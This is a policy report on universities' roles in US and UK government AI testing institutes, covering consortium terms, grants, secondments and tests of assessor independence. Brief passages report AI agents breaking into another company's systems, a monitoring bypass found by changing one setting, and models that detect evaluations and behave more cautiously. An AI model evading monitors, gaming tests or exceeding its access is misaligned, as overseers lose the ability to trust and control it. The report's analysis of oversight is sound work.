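# Universities in government AI safety institutes: consortium membership, research grants and secondments

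## Government AI testing institutes and the part universities play in them

AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI models and study how to test them. The United States and the United Kingdom set up the first two in November 2023, around the time of an international AI safety summit hosted by Britain, and several other countries followed. The institutes focus mainly on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which a small number of companies build. Universities take part by joining a US research consortium, holding grants from the British institute, and lending staff to government testing teams.

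A developer that tests its own model has an interest in the result. Academics seem like natural outside assessors because they have the training and usually have no product to sell, but most of the other resources a test requires belong to others.

### What it takes to test a frontier model

University researchers can pay to use a company's model once it is released. Pre-deployment testing is harder to arrange because only the developer has the model before release. Ordinary access also limits what researchers can measure, because developers train their public models to refuse dangerous requests. A refusal reveals little about what the model could do for someone who found a way past it, so testers want a version with the safeguards turned down or off. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement from the US National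 Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), developers "frequently" supply government testers with models that have reduced or removed safeguards. Universities rarely have a standing arrangement to receive such models, and developers have obvious reasons not to share them widely.

Testing also takes computing power, though how much this limits universities depends on the test. In Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), US congressman Jay Obernolte warns that advanced AI research "might only be done behind closed doors by large companies". He was arguing for a shared national computing resource for researchers and students, and was concerned with the cost of training models. Running a finished model costs far less than training one, so his warning applies only partly to testing. It applies most to long tests, in which a model works on a task for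 hours and the tester repeats the run many times.

Universities do have expert staff. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a recent test that the company Scale AI built with the US institute. It has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Experts selected the questions and PhD-level evaluators reviewed them. Scale then tested about 30 frontier models and found that those which recognised a question as risky still answered it in most cases. Scale keeps the questions private because training on them would inflate a model's score. A chemistry department has people who could write such questions, but it is less likely to have people who can also engineer tests for AI systems, and the institutes compete with AI companies to hire them.

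Some tests assess whether a model could help somebody make a chemical weapon or attack a power grid, and a full answer key to such a test would itself be dangerous. Part of the work is classified. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that another congressman, Josh Gottheimer, thinks outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. Gottheimer was promoting his own bill to make those reviews compulsory and did not single out universities, but most university departments also lack that capacity and those clearances. A government institute can in principle supply the clearances and access, but it needs the universities' expertise.

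### The US institute, from "safety" to "super intelligence"

The American institute began with President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023, which gave NIST, a Commerce Department agency best known for measurement and technical standards, a list of tasks in AI evaluation. NIST (2023) called for members of a new consortium on 2 November, a day after the US government announced the US AI Safety Institute at the British summit. At that point the institute aimed to improve organisations' ability to evaluate AI systems, and the consortium was to help make those systems "safe and trustworthy". In August 2024, NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* described the institute's mission as advancing "the science of AI safety" and addressing the risks of advanced systems.

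In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, commerce secretary in the Trump administration, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* judged that the body's primary role had stayed more or less the same, and CAISI did continue to evaluate models, make voluntary agreements with companies and help industry write voluntary standards. Its stated priorities changed more than its duties. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) gave CAISI five focus areas, none of which contains the word "safety"; they include the adoption of AI throughout the US economy, competition with China and the secure deployment of American AI.

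The latest name comes from an order that President Trump signed in September 2026. The order, quoted in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, requires federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their websites, reports and other non-statutory documents. Researchers normally use the new term for a hypothetical machine that surpasses people in every field, but the order gives it the existing legal definition of AI, which is broad enough to include a spam filter. An agency's use of the term therefore doesn't indicate how capable a system is.

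In late November 2026, NIST's website gave the institute's name as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) and described it as industry's main point of contact with the US government for testing. Its evaluators are to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". They also assess foreign models, including for hidden backdoors, and the centre is to represent US interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. A university researcher studying discrimination by AI systems, for example, would find little in that mission related to their work.

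On 29 May 2026, NIST renamed the AI Safety Institute Consortium (AISIC) the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium and shifted its focus to "AI measurement, innovation and adoption". When NIST updated the page for applicants on 20 October, it kept the title "NIST AI Consortium", although the text below it now refers to a measurement science for super intelligence.

The institute has no statute of its own and still lacked permanent legal standing in May 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Roll Call reports that the House science committee voted unanimously in June for a bill that would put the institute into law, rename it again and provide $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, compared with the up to $10 million Congress had appropriated for fiscal 2026. By mid-October Congress had still passed no federal AI law, according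 to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Because the institute rests on executive decisions, the executive can easily rearrange it. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, four days into the job. Tom's Hardware links this to official unease about his past at Anthropic, an AI developer then in dispute with the administration.

### The UK institute

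The British government formed the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 from a frontier AI taskforce created earlier that year, and placed it in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and said it would focus on risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech. The institute may since have moved to another department. *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), a speech by Narayan, the minister for AI, was published under the name of a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade.

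UK AISI is much larger than the US institute. Transformer's July 2026 analysis, *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, puts its funding at almost six times that of the US institute and its staff at more than three times. The British government announced a further £120 million for it in October, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Transformer also argues that the British testers are more productive, noting that OpenAI's and Anthropic's published reports on their latest models listed several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by the US institute. But those reports may leave out some of the US institute's findings, because the American agreements allow for classified testing and developers would not publish classified results.

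Despite its size, UK AISI has no legal power to compel a developer to submit a model or to stop a release. According to Transformer, it has softer influence through its work with other agencies and its staff's close government ties. The institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports that when the government announced new AI security measures in October 2026, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, objected that there was "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers".

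### Access by agreement

Both institutes therefore rely on developers' permission to test frontier models. The US institute signed its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. These memoranda of understanding gave it access to major new models before and after their public release, and provided for joint research on evaluating and reducing risks. In May 2026 NIST announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which brought the total to five developers, and said that it had renegotiated the earlier agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities. NIST reported more than 40 completed evaluations by then, some of unreleased models.

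The agreements require little of the companies. According to Transformer, nobody in the federal government or at the AI developers has a legal duty to heed the institute. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a framework under which developers may give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. MeriTalk notes that the order explicitly says the framework is not to be read as compulsory licensing. Gottheimer and a Republican colleague introduced their bill for mandatory reviews on 10 November. It would give the model to the National Security Agency, but it has not become law.

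The arrangement in Britain is also voluntary. In 2025 the government signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind that cover AI security among other things, but these are statements of intent that no court would enforce. British access has also turned out to depend on the US government. Muncaster (2026) reports in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* that UK AISI resumed testing frontier models after the United States had blocked access for testers outside the country. In its announcement, carried in WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the British government credits the new evaluations to work "with leading AI developers and the US Government". A British academic who relies on UK AISI for access to an unreleased American model therefore depends on the developer and both governments.

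### How universities take part

In the United States, universities take part through consortium membership. A university joins as an organisation and signs a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), the contract under which a US federal laboratory and an outside body do research together. Individuals cannot join on their own. The university contributes expertise, data and staff time, and NIST shares information about the consortium's projects. Joint results go into guidelines and draft standards. NIST does not pay the university, because US law does not let a federal laboratory pay its partner under a CRADA. NIST says the consortium, which it began assembling in 2023, has more than 280 member organisations, including companies.

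Member universities help develop methods for evaluating AI models, but membership does not give them a role in testing unreleased models. The US institute's own staff and other government evaluators apply the methods to the models that companies hand over. NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* lists six groups for the renamed consortium. Their work includes drafting testing standards, designing templates to document models and datasets, and finding gaps in evaluation science. One group will share methods relevant to chemical and biological security, the closest any of them comes to the institute's national-security work.

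Under a research grant, the institute funds a university's researchers to work at their own institution on a project they proposed. The institute receives the results, which are normally published as well. *Strengthening AI Resilience*, from the AI Security Institute, describes UK AISI's Systemic AI Safety Grants, which awarded up to £200,000 each to 20 projects chosen from more than 300 applications. A team at Oxford is studying the safety of AI agents that operate a computer, and one at Nottingham is working out how to investigate AI accidents and learn from them. Neither project obviously requires access to an unreleased model, and the same is true of a good deal of useful academic work on AI risk.

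Secondment brings academics closer to the models than any other route. A seconded academic works inside the institute while keeping their university post, and gains access to confidential information. The results stay with the institute unless it agrees to publish them, and the institute usually reimburses the university for some or all of the academic's salary.

In each case a public body acts as an intermediary between the academic and the company that built the model, so the academic no longer has to ask the developer for access or money. This is a gain if the developer would otherwise choose its own critics. But the developer can still refuse the institute access, and the institute answers to ministers or, in the US, to the White House, which has changed the institute's name and priorities more than once and in June 2026 stopped it from publishing its assessments of models. Working through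 the state may therefore replace academics' dependence on developers with dependence on government.

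## What it means for an academic assessor to be independent

A university researcher who tests AI models may depend on the developer, the government, their employer or whoever funds the project. People who call such a researcher "independent" may mean independent of any one of these four, and a researcher can be independent of one but not another.

### Four notions of independence

Academic freedom belongs to the individual scholar. UNESCO (1997) defined it in the first international recommendation on university teachers. Paragraph 27, reprinted in the Canadian Association of University Teachers' *A Look at the UNESCO Recommendation*, covers teaching, research and publication. It entitles academics to criticise their own institution and to do their jobs without fear of "repression by the state or any other source". It doesn't oblige anyone to give scholars access to what they want to study,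 so a developer that withholds its model does not breach academic freedom.

A university has institutional autonomy if it, rather than a ministry or a donor, decides whom to appoint, what to teach and which research contracts to accept. Autonomy often protects academic freedom, but the two can conflict. For example, an autonomous university may sign a contract that lets a sponsor withhold results, which limits its researchers' freedom to publish.

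An auditor's independence concerns their relationship to what they assess. In the United States, auditors of government programmes follow *Government Auditing Standards* (2024), known as the Yellow Book, from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO's *Updating Government Auditing Standards* explains that auditors must be independent both in mind and in appearance. Independence of mind means that no outside interest affects the auditor's judgement. Independence in appearance means that an informed outsider would have no good reason to suspect that one does. GAO gives the example of an auditor who should not audit a federal loan programme for small businesses because they are enrolled in it. Other people could not be sure that the auditor's judgement was fair, even if it was.

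An assessor can be independent of the organization it assesses without being independent of the state. GAO, for example, is part of the US government but independent of the agencies it audits. A government team that tests a company's model can likewise be independent of the company, but it still answers to a government with its own interests. Governments buy AI systems and often want their national AI industry to succeed. The US institute, for instance, is tasked with opposing burdensome regulation abroad.

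A tenured professor who owns shares in an AI developer has academic freedom but lacks auditor independence when testing that developer's model. A government inspector without such shares may have auditor independence, but has neither academic freedom nor independence from the state.

All four notions are meant to guard against capture, in which an assessor comes to serve the interests of a body it assesses or depends on. This can happen without bribery. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues note in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) that few people are qualified to evaluate advanced AI, and that this group overlaps heavily with developers' staff. They cite research that found evaluators and company employees often share social networks and ideas about which risks matter, and that warned of an ideological "monoculture". Assessors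 who depend on a ministry could come to share its outlook in the same way.

Capture is hard to observe because it happens largely in people's minds. The terms of an arrangement are much easier to check. They show who could pressure the assessor, but not whether anyone has done so or whether the assessor gave in.

### Six tests

According to Kalkar and colleagues, frontier developers in the current market largely control what evaluators assess, who does the testing, who pays and what the public learns. Different parties can hold these powers, and six tests help to separate them: who chooses the question, who grants access, who sets the method, who decides on the release of results, who pays, and who can end the arrangement and with what consequences. An arrangement passes or fails each test according to whether the assessor is independent of a particular party, such as the developer or the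 government.

An assessor passes the test on choice of question if they, rather than a party with a stake in the answer, decide what to investigate, and if they can follow up whatever they find. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want auditors to be able to widen an inquiry partway through, because a company can satisfy a narrow one and leave serious risks unexamined. A developer can also influence the question by shaping what counts as a risk. Kalkar and colleagues point to a draft bill that Anthropic took to Congress, under which the government would act only on an imminent catastrophe, such as a cyberattack that could kill 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. An assessor whose remit followed that bill could choose every experiment freely and still never study a hiring tool that rejects good applicants. Even so, Kalkar and colleagues want lawmakers,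 not evaluators, to decide which risks deserve regulation. This makes sense for a licensed inspector, but part of an academic's job is to raise risks that lawmakers have not thought of.

Access passes if the assessor can obtain what the test requires and no interested party can withhold it to avoid a bad result. Legal authority does not always secure such access. Kalkar and colleagues describe how Michigan's state auditor asked the state's unemployment agency for data about an algorithm it used. The agency relied on an outside software company to answer such requests and failed to supply complete and timely data, which impeded the audits. Kalkar and colleagues propose that evaluators list the evidence they need before they start, that an oversight body check whether the list is proportionate, and that an arbitrator make a binding decision if the company objects. They also want "insufficient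 evidence" to count as a valid finding, so that a company can't obtain a pass by withholding information.

An independent assessor should decide how to test the model and what counts as success or failure. An assessor who merely confirms results on measures the developer picked is not independent. The assessor can still use a standard method, as long as an interested party didn't write it. Practical limits can restrict an assessor as much as instructions do. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and could not query the model involved. There was so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were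 often unreliable.

An arrangement passes the test on release if the assessor decides what becomes public, apart from narrow exceptions agreed in advance, such as instructions for an attack. It fails if an interested party can delay, rewrite or suppress the findings. Charnock and colleagues propose letting a developer read a draft report and remove sensitive details, while the evaluator keeps editorial control and tells readers whether the missing material affects the conclusions.

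Payment is the best-known source of dependence. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Kalkar and colleagues use this history to argue that developers should pay into a compulsory common fund, whose administrator would choose and pay the evaluators. This would keep assessors independent because developers would bear the cost without gaining influence. An assessor isn't independent if the developer both selects and pays them. Brundage and colleagues point out that fixing the fee regardless of the result isn't enough, because the assessor may still hope for more work or continued access. They would also bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company and discourage audit firms from relying heavily on one client. Other industries typically set that threshold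 at 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. The academic equivalent might be a laboratory that gets most of its research money from one source.

An arrangement fails the remaining test if an interested party that dislikes the findings can end it at will and leave the assessor with heavy losses, such as research staff it can no longer pay. Members of Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what users may post, have some protection as individuals. According to Kalkar and colleagues, Meta can't dismiss them, because a separate trust holds their contracts and its trustees must agree before one ends. But the trust needs periodic top-ups from Meta, so the board as a whole depends on the company's willingness to continue.

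### Four cases compared

Suppose four academics want to know whether an AI model would help someone carry out a cyberattack. The first tests the public version with money from her department's budget. The second works under contract for the developer, which supplies an unreleased version and defines the scope but lets him choose the methods. The developer must approve any publication and can cancel the contract at any time. The third holds a government grant from a programme on cyber risk. She designed the project, tests the public version and may publish freely, but the government can terminate the grant, which pays for two research posts. The fourth has joined a government testing team for a year. The developer lends the team an unreleased model under a voluntary agreement. The government reimburses the university for his salary, and the university keeps his post open.

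| Test | At the university's own expense | Paid by the developer | Government grant | Lent to a government team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Passes | Fails: the developer sets the scope | Passes against the developer; the government limits the theme | Fails against the government, which sets the team's work |
| Access | Fails: the developer offers only the public version | Fails: the developer can withdraw the model | Fails: the developer offers only the public version | Fails: the developer can refuse the government |
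| Method | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails against the government, whose team decides |
| Release | Passes | Fails: the developer can block publication | Passes | Fails against the government, which keeps the results |
| Payment | Passes | Fails: the developer pays | Passes against the developer, fails against the government | Passes against the developer, fails against the government |
| Ending | Passes: she loses one study at most | Fails: the developer can cancel at will | Fails against the government: two posts depend on the grant | Passes: he returns to his university post |

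All four academics depend on the developer for access, because it decides who may use its model and in what form. The two with access to the unreleased version can learn more, but they are no less dependent. Their other weaknesses differ. The contractor depends on the developer for almost everything except his methods. The grant holder is as independent of the developer as her colleague with the departmental budget, but less independent of the government. The academic on the testing team has a secure job to return to but controls neither the work nor the results.

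An assessor's dependence on the government matters more when the government prefers a particular answer. The government may have no preference about whether a model is found to help hackers, but it probably does if it has just bought the model for its own departments or promoted the developer as a national success. A grant holder studying whether a government chatbot gives poor advice to benefit claimants would be assessing her own funder.

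Anyone who calls an assessor independent therefore has to say of whom and in what respects. The grant holder, for example, depends on the developer only for access. She depends on the government for her funding, but not in her methods or publications. Scoring an assessor by the number of respects in which she is independent would be a mistake, because a party that can suppress her results may not need any other power over her.

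### Independence from companies and from governments

Most proposals for AI evaluation focus on assessors' ties to companies. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) examined nine auditing regimes, including those for aircraft, medical software and nuclear plant cybersecurity, to work out who should evaluate advanced AI. They sort auditors into public bodies, outsiders appointed by public bodies, outsiders selected by the company, and the company's own staff. Universities can be among the outsiders that public bodies appoint. An auditor counts as independent if it acts in the public interest and has no conflict of interest, such as being selected or paid by the company it assesses.

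By this standard, Stein and colleagues consider public bodies "likely independent". They recommend that public bodies or their appointees take part directly in tests where the possible harm is severe and poorly understood and the information is sensitive, as happens in aviation. Under public supervision, private firms could do more routine work, such as running standard benchmarks or checking a company's management procedures. Outsiders appointed by a public body are likely to have fewer conflicts of interest than those the company selects, but they can still have some, for instance if they also consult for the company. They may also get less access than government staff and need security clearances.

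The study gives limited support to using universities as publicly appointed assessors. It describes how other industries divide the work but does not measure how well their audits perform, so it can't show that public auditors reach better conclusions. It also gives little attention to dependence on the state. An appendix lists politicisation, corruption and officials' hopes of a job in the industry as possible exceptions to public bodies' independence. For an academic who works through a government institute, politicisation is a central risk. Stein and colleagues wrote in 2024, before the Trump administration rewrote the US institute's priorities.

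Later proposals mention the political risk but offer few safeguards against it. Brundage and colleagues say that auditors should be free of "commercial or political influence", but they also include government entities among the possible auditors. Their detailed safeguards, such as disclosure of financial ties and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, mostly address commercial influence. Kalkar and colleagues suggest it may be wise to protect the body that licenses evaluators from political shifts and funding restrictions. They concede that political and ideological conflicts are harder to identify than financial ones, and call for more research.

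Recent legislation has the same emphasis. An Illinois law enacted in July 2026 requires large frontier developers to undergo annual audits from 2028 by outside auditors who are "financially independent" of frontier companies. A bill in Ohio would license evaluators that can show independence from the AI industry. Neither condition would exclude an assessor funded entirely by government. Under California's new law, a state agency judges whether evaluators seeking official recognition have demonstrated their independence.

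Researchers disagree more about how close assessors should get to developers. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. Charnock and colleagues favour such arrangements, on terms that protect the evaluator's access and editorial control. Kalkar and colleagues worry that such arrangements will make evaluation on the developers' terms seem normal. An evaluator could work inside a company while a common fund selected and paid them, which makes the two positions easier to reconcile. Daily contact might still lead the evaluator to adopt the company's view of its own risks, and neither proposal has been in use long enough to show how often that would happen.

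Many of the people who write about independent evaluation would benefit if governments required more of it, though their arguments may still be right. *Frontier AI Auditing* has co-authors on the staff of METR and Apollo Research, which evaluate AI models. Two of Kalkar's co-authors organise a university initiative that tests AI in everyday use, and they argue in their paper that policymakers should support this kind of evaluation.

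### No ties but no access, and access without publication

Suppose a professor has a permanent post, takes no money from developers or the government, and publishes whatever she likes, but has only the public version of a model. She would pass every test of independence except access, and she would still be unable to find out a great deal about the model.

METR's work at Anthropic in March 2026 illustrates what the professor would miss. Charnock and colleagues describe how a METR employee spent three weeks probing the systems Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company. METR found that changing a single setting relabelled an agent's activity so that it bypassed the monitoring altogether. It reported that some of the weaknesses it found would have been "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. The professor could not have discovered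 these, however independent she was. She also could not examine earlier versions of the model, which may show signs of deception during training that disappear before release.

Stein and colleagues treat access as a quality of an auditor separate from independence, alongside resources and competence, but control over an assessor's access is a form of power over the assessor. The professor sees little, which limits what she can find out, and the developer decides what she sees, which limits her independence. Her conclusions about the public model are her own and deserve to be taken seriously, but if she vouched for the company's internal safety, she would only be repeating its claims. Legal protection for outside testers, which Brundage and colleagues recommend, would make her work less risky but would not give her access to the unreleased model.

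An academic on a government testing team might have access to the unreleased model, choose his own methods and have no financial ties to the developer, but need the government's permission to publish. His work could be honest and very useful. The developer can fix the flaws he finds, and ministers can act on his warnings.

An academic assessor can keep secrets and still be independent, as assessors in many fields do. Kalkar and colleagues propose giving the full report to the company and the body that supervises evaluators, and to a regulator or court where necessary. The public would get a statement of what the evaluators tested, the overall result and its limits. An academic who agreed to similar terms, and who could publish the overall result without anyone's approval, would pass the test on release. An academic fails it if the government can withhold the result because it would embarrass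 a minister or a favoured company. People outside government then cannot tell a model that did well from one whose failure the government concealed.

He has also given up part of his academic freedom, which UNESCO defines to include the freedom to publish research results. He may have done so willingly and for a good reason, such as the chance to prevent serious harm. But if a minister later quotes only the reassuring parts of his report, he may not be allowed to tell anyone about the rest.

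## What a university signs when it joins the NIST consortium

Universities that joined the NIST consortium signed its standard cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA). The agreement's terms on money, decisions, publication and exit limit how independently they can work within the consortium. A university can give up some control over publication even if it never handles a secret model.

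Applicants first sent NIST a letter of interest. NIST accepted letters from 2 November 2023 to 15 January 2024, received more than 600, and had admitted more than 200 organisations by 8 February. In December 2023 it released a reference copy of the CRADA so applicants could read the terms before committing. According to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023), any organisation with expertise, products, data or models to contribute could apply. NIST could offer a separate agreement to organisations legally barred from signing a CRADA, so some members may have joined on other terms.

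### Who joined and what they offered

The founding list that NIST published in February 2024 has 225 entries, including one duplicate. About 117 of the members are companies, which is about half of the membership. Universities account for 38 entries, or about a sixth. These come from 36 institutions, because Oklahoma and Buffalo each enrolled two units. Most of the other members are non-profit groups, trade associations and research institutes, and a few are government bodies.

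This count uses a broad definition of "university". It includes MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which works mainly for the Defense Department, and a consortium of historically Black colleges in Atlanta. Several universities enrolled only one unit, such as Purdue's Governance and Responsible AI Lab or Duquesne's centre for ethics. In those cases, membership may have involved a few interested professors and little of the rest of the university.

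The companies included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so academics were to design evaluation methods with developers whose models those methods might later test. Developers know how their systems work and are more likely to use a method they helped to write. But they could also steer a group away from tests their models would do badly on.

The University at Albany made some of the most specific promises. Nolan (2024), in *UAlbany Partners on New U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium*, reports that the university's researchers would develop benchmarks for potentially harmful capabilities, work on secure ways to build generative AI, and help provide test environments for new systems. The university also offered its supercomputers and its Center for Advanced Red Teaming. Red teaming means attacking a system, or acting as an adversary, to find its weaknesses.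 The centre had run such exercises for governments and industry since 2019, and its director hoped to help write standards for red teaming AI.

The University of South Dakota also joined the consortium, though it is not on the founding list. In the university's *USD Announces Participation in Department of Commerce Consortium Dedicated to AI Safety*, principal investigator KC Santosh, a computer scientist, said that he would work in four of the groups and that the university would bring AI models, risk assessment tools and its own algorithms.

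Most of the other universities were vaguer. In statements NIST collected from members, Stanford's Percy Liang and Daniel Ho pointed to HELM, their university's benchmark for AI models, and said they looked forward to shaping future standards. The University of Southern California offered expertise in security, privacy and "evaluation testbeds". Iowa State planned to study the risks of advanced AI tools and design verifiable ways to reduce them. An Ohio State engineer expected to provide "valuable input" for guidance documents. Carnegie Mellon described the consortium as a platform for conversations about safe AI. The University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's *Information and Intelligence Group Announces Participation in Department of Commerce Consortium* lists only two aims, contributing to public policy and to socially responsible AI.

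These press statements, written to welcome a new partnership, show that academics expected their universities to supply methods, tools and advice. None mentions testing a model before its release. The statements aren't evidence of what the universities later did.

### Money and decisions

Under clauses 3.3 and 3.5 of the CRADA, each member pays NIST $1,000 a year and receives no funding from it. The fee is low for a NIST consortium. NIST's *Additive Construction by Extrusion (ACE) Consortium* (2023), the notice for a consortium on 3D-printed construction, requires members to pay $10,000 a year or contribute the equivalent in kind.

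For a university, staff time is the larger cost. A professor who spends half a day a week on a working group gives up about a tenth of her working time, and if a doctoral student helps, the university has to find the stipend elsewhere. A large company can more easily assign someone full time. Universities may therefore have less influence over a draft than their share of the membership suggests, because the people who write the text and attend every meeting usually have the most say.

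The lack of funding also protects members. A professor who thinks a draft standard is weak can say so within the group without risking her laboratory's budget or any researcher's salary, because NIST has no grant to cut.

She can't insist on changing the draft, however, because clauses 3.6 and 3.7 give NIST's consortium manager final authority over the working groups and their decisions. If several universities want a group to study how AI models treat job applicants and the company members object, the universities can make their case, but the manager decides. He could side with the universities even though companies are in the majority, which is an advantage over a simple vote. He could also reject a proposal that every member supports.

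That power matters less if the manager wants only a sound technical result, and NIST had a good reputation for this in 2024. In his statement to NIST, Purdue's Daniel Schiff praised its record of "open collaboration" on an earlier framework for managing AI risks. But that reputation rests on NIST's past conduct, and the contract gives the power to whoever runs the consortium.

### When a member may publish

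Under clause 4.5, a member may not disclose the results of its consortium research to outsiders until NIST publishes the members' collective results. Before publishing them, NIST gives members 30 days to review them for proprietary information.

Suppose a university group works on red teaming under the consortium's research plan. On 10 March it finds that a popular test makes AI models look safer than they are, because the models detect the test and respond more cautiously. NIST combines this finding with other members' work and circulates the collective results on 1 December. The review ends on 31 December, and NIST publishes on 15 January. The group may publish its own paper from that date, just over ten months after the discovery.

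In the meantime, the group may tell other consortium members about the faulty test. A developer that belongs to the consortium could learn of the fault in March and usefully stop relying on the test. It could also keep advertising its score on that test until January, and the academics who knew about the fault could not warn the public. Hospitals or schools choosing an AI system over the summer would have no way of knowing about the problem unless they were members too.

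Ten months is a long time in this field because developers often release new models more than once a year. The models the group tested could be out of date by January. A doctoral student may need the paper to apply for jobs in the autumn. A team outside the consortium could make the same discovery in June, publish immediately and get the credit.

The wait could also be much longer. Clause 4.5 makes the group wait until NIST publishes, however long that takes. If NIST drops the project or never finishes its report, the restriction has no obvious end. The 30-day review doesn't help, because it begins only when NIST circulates something. Leaving the consortium doesn't clearly help either, because the clause ties the end of the restriction to NIST's publication. A cautious university would ask for NIST's written permission before publishing, which leaves the decision with NIST.

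Coordinating publication may make members more willing to share unfinished work, because they know that others won't announce it the next day. It also serves NIST's interest in preventing one member from presenting a preliminary result as the consortium's view. A shorter restriction could serve both purposes. The group could send its paper to the other members, give them 30 days to identify proprietary information, and then publish under its own name with a note that NIST had not endorsed it. In the example, the public would then learn about the faulty test in the spring.

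Clause 4.5 doesn't cover a university's other research. The same group could test a publicly available model in a separate project and publish when it liked, even if the results embarrassed a consortium member. Stanford, for instance, did not hand over control of HELM by joining, but the clause would cover a version of HELM that its researchers built for a working group under the research plan.

The two kinds of work can be hard to separate. A professor might use one dataset for both, or get an idea for her own study from a working group. The safest course is to decide before the research begins which project each experiment belongs to, and to keep separate records. Otherwise the university may have to argue about which project the work belongs to when a paper is ready and a conference deadline is close.

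### The fundamental research rule

American universities have another reason to avoid restrictions on publication. US export controls apply to technical knowledge as well as goods, and sharing controlled knowledge with a foreign national can count as an export, known as a "deemed export", even if both work in the same American laboratory. Basic and applied research has long been exempt, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) explains. Without the exemption, a professor might need to check every student's nationality before discussing an experiment.

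The exemption grew out of a Cold War dispute about Soviet access to American science. In 1982 a National Academy of Sciences panel, chaired by former Cornell president Dale Corson, studied how US technology was reaching the Soviet Union and found that universities and open scientific communication had contributed little to the transfer. The Reagan administration then set out its policy in *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), better known as National Security Decision Directive 189.

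The directive defines fundamental research as basic and applied research in science and engineering whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share widely, as distinct from proprietary research and industrial development. If national security requires the government to control the results of federally funded fundamental research at a university, the government must classify them. Agencies are supposed to consider whether classification is needed before they award a grant. They may not otherwise restrict how unclassified work is conducted or reported unless a statute provides for it.

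The directive is still in force. The Defense Department reaffirmed it in 2010, according to the National Academies' *Confucius Institutes at U.S. Institutions of Higher Education*. Mayer Brown called it "still-current" in March 2026 but warned that the government might narrow the exemption for projects or collaborators that pose greater security risks.

The directive that unclassified research should be free of restrictions covers federally funded research, and consortium members receive no money from NIST. A university that pays for its own work and voluntarily accepts a delay under clause 4.5 therefore probably falls outside the directive, even though the clause holds back unclassified results by contract. This is less clear if another federal agency pays for the research. For example, one of Oklahoma's two founding members is an institute for trustworthy AI in weather forecasting, funded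 by the National Science Foundation. If the institute contributed results from that work, it could argue that NIST had no right to delay their publication. NIST might reply that CRADAs have their own basis in statute.

The export regulations are more detailed and don't depend on who funds the research. They are administered by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which, like NIST, is part of the Commerce Department. BIS's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* excludes technology or software from the regulations if it comes from fundamental research and the researchers intend to publish it. Researchers count as intending to publish if they are free to do so without restriction.

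The regulations allow some reviews before publication. A review may briefly delay a paper to protect patent rights, and a sponsor may check that a paper doesn't accidentally reveal proprietary information the sponsor supplied. Federal agencies and federally funded research centres may review their own scientists' work. The consortium's 30-day review resembles the sponsor's check, although a company in the consortium doesn't necessarily sponsor the university's research. The longer wait for NIST to publish isn't any of these kinds of review.

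The university group's work could therefore still be fundamental research, but its results would not count as "intended to be published" between March and January. During that time, any technology or software among them could be subject to the export regulations. The group may then need a licence to share it with a foreign colleague, depending on what the technology is and which country the colleague comes from. A general finding that a test is unreliable is unlikely to cause trouble, but a software tool for probing a model's knowledge of dangerous chemistry might.

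Once all the restrictions on publication have expired, the results qualify for the exemption again. The BIS rule for research that scholars voluntarily submit to government review before publication has the same outcome if they release the work in line with that review. The university therefore loses the exemption only during the delay, though it may never regain it if NIST never publishes and never lifts the restriction.

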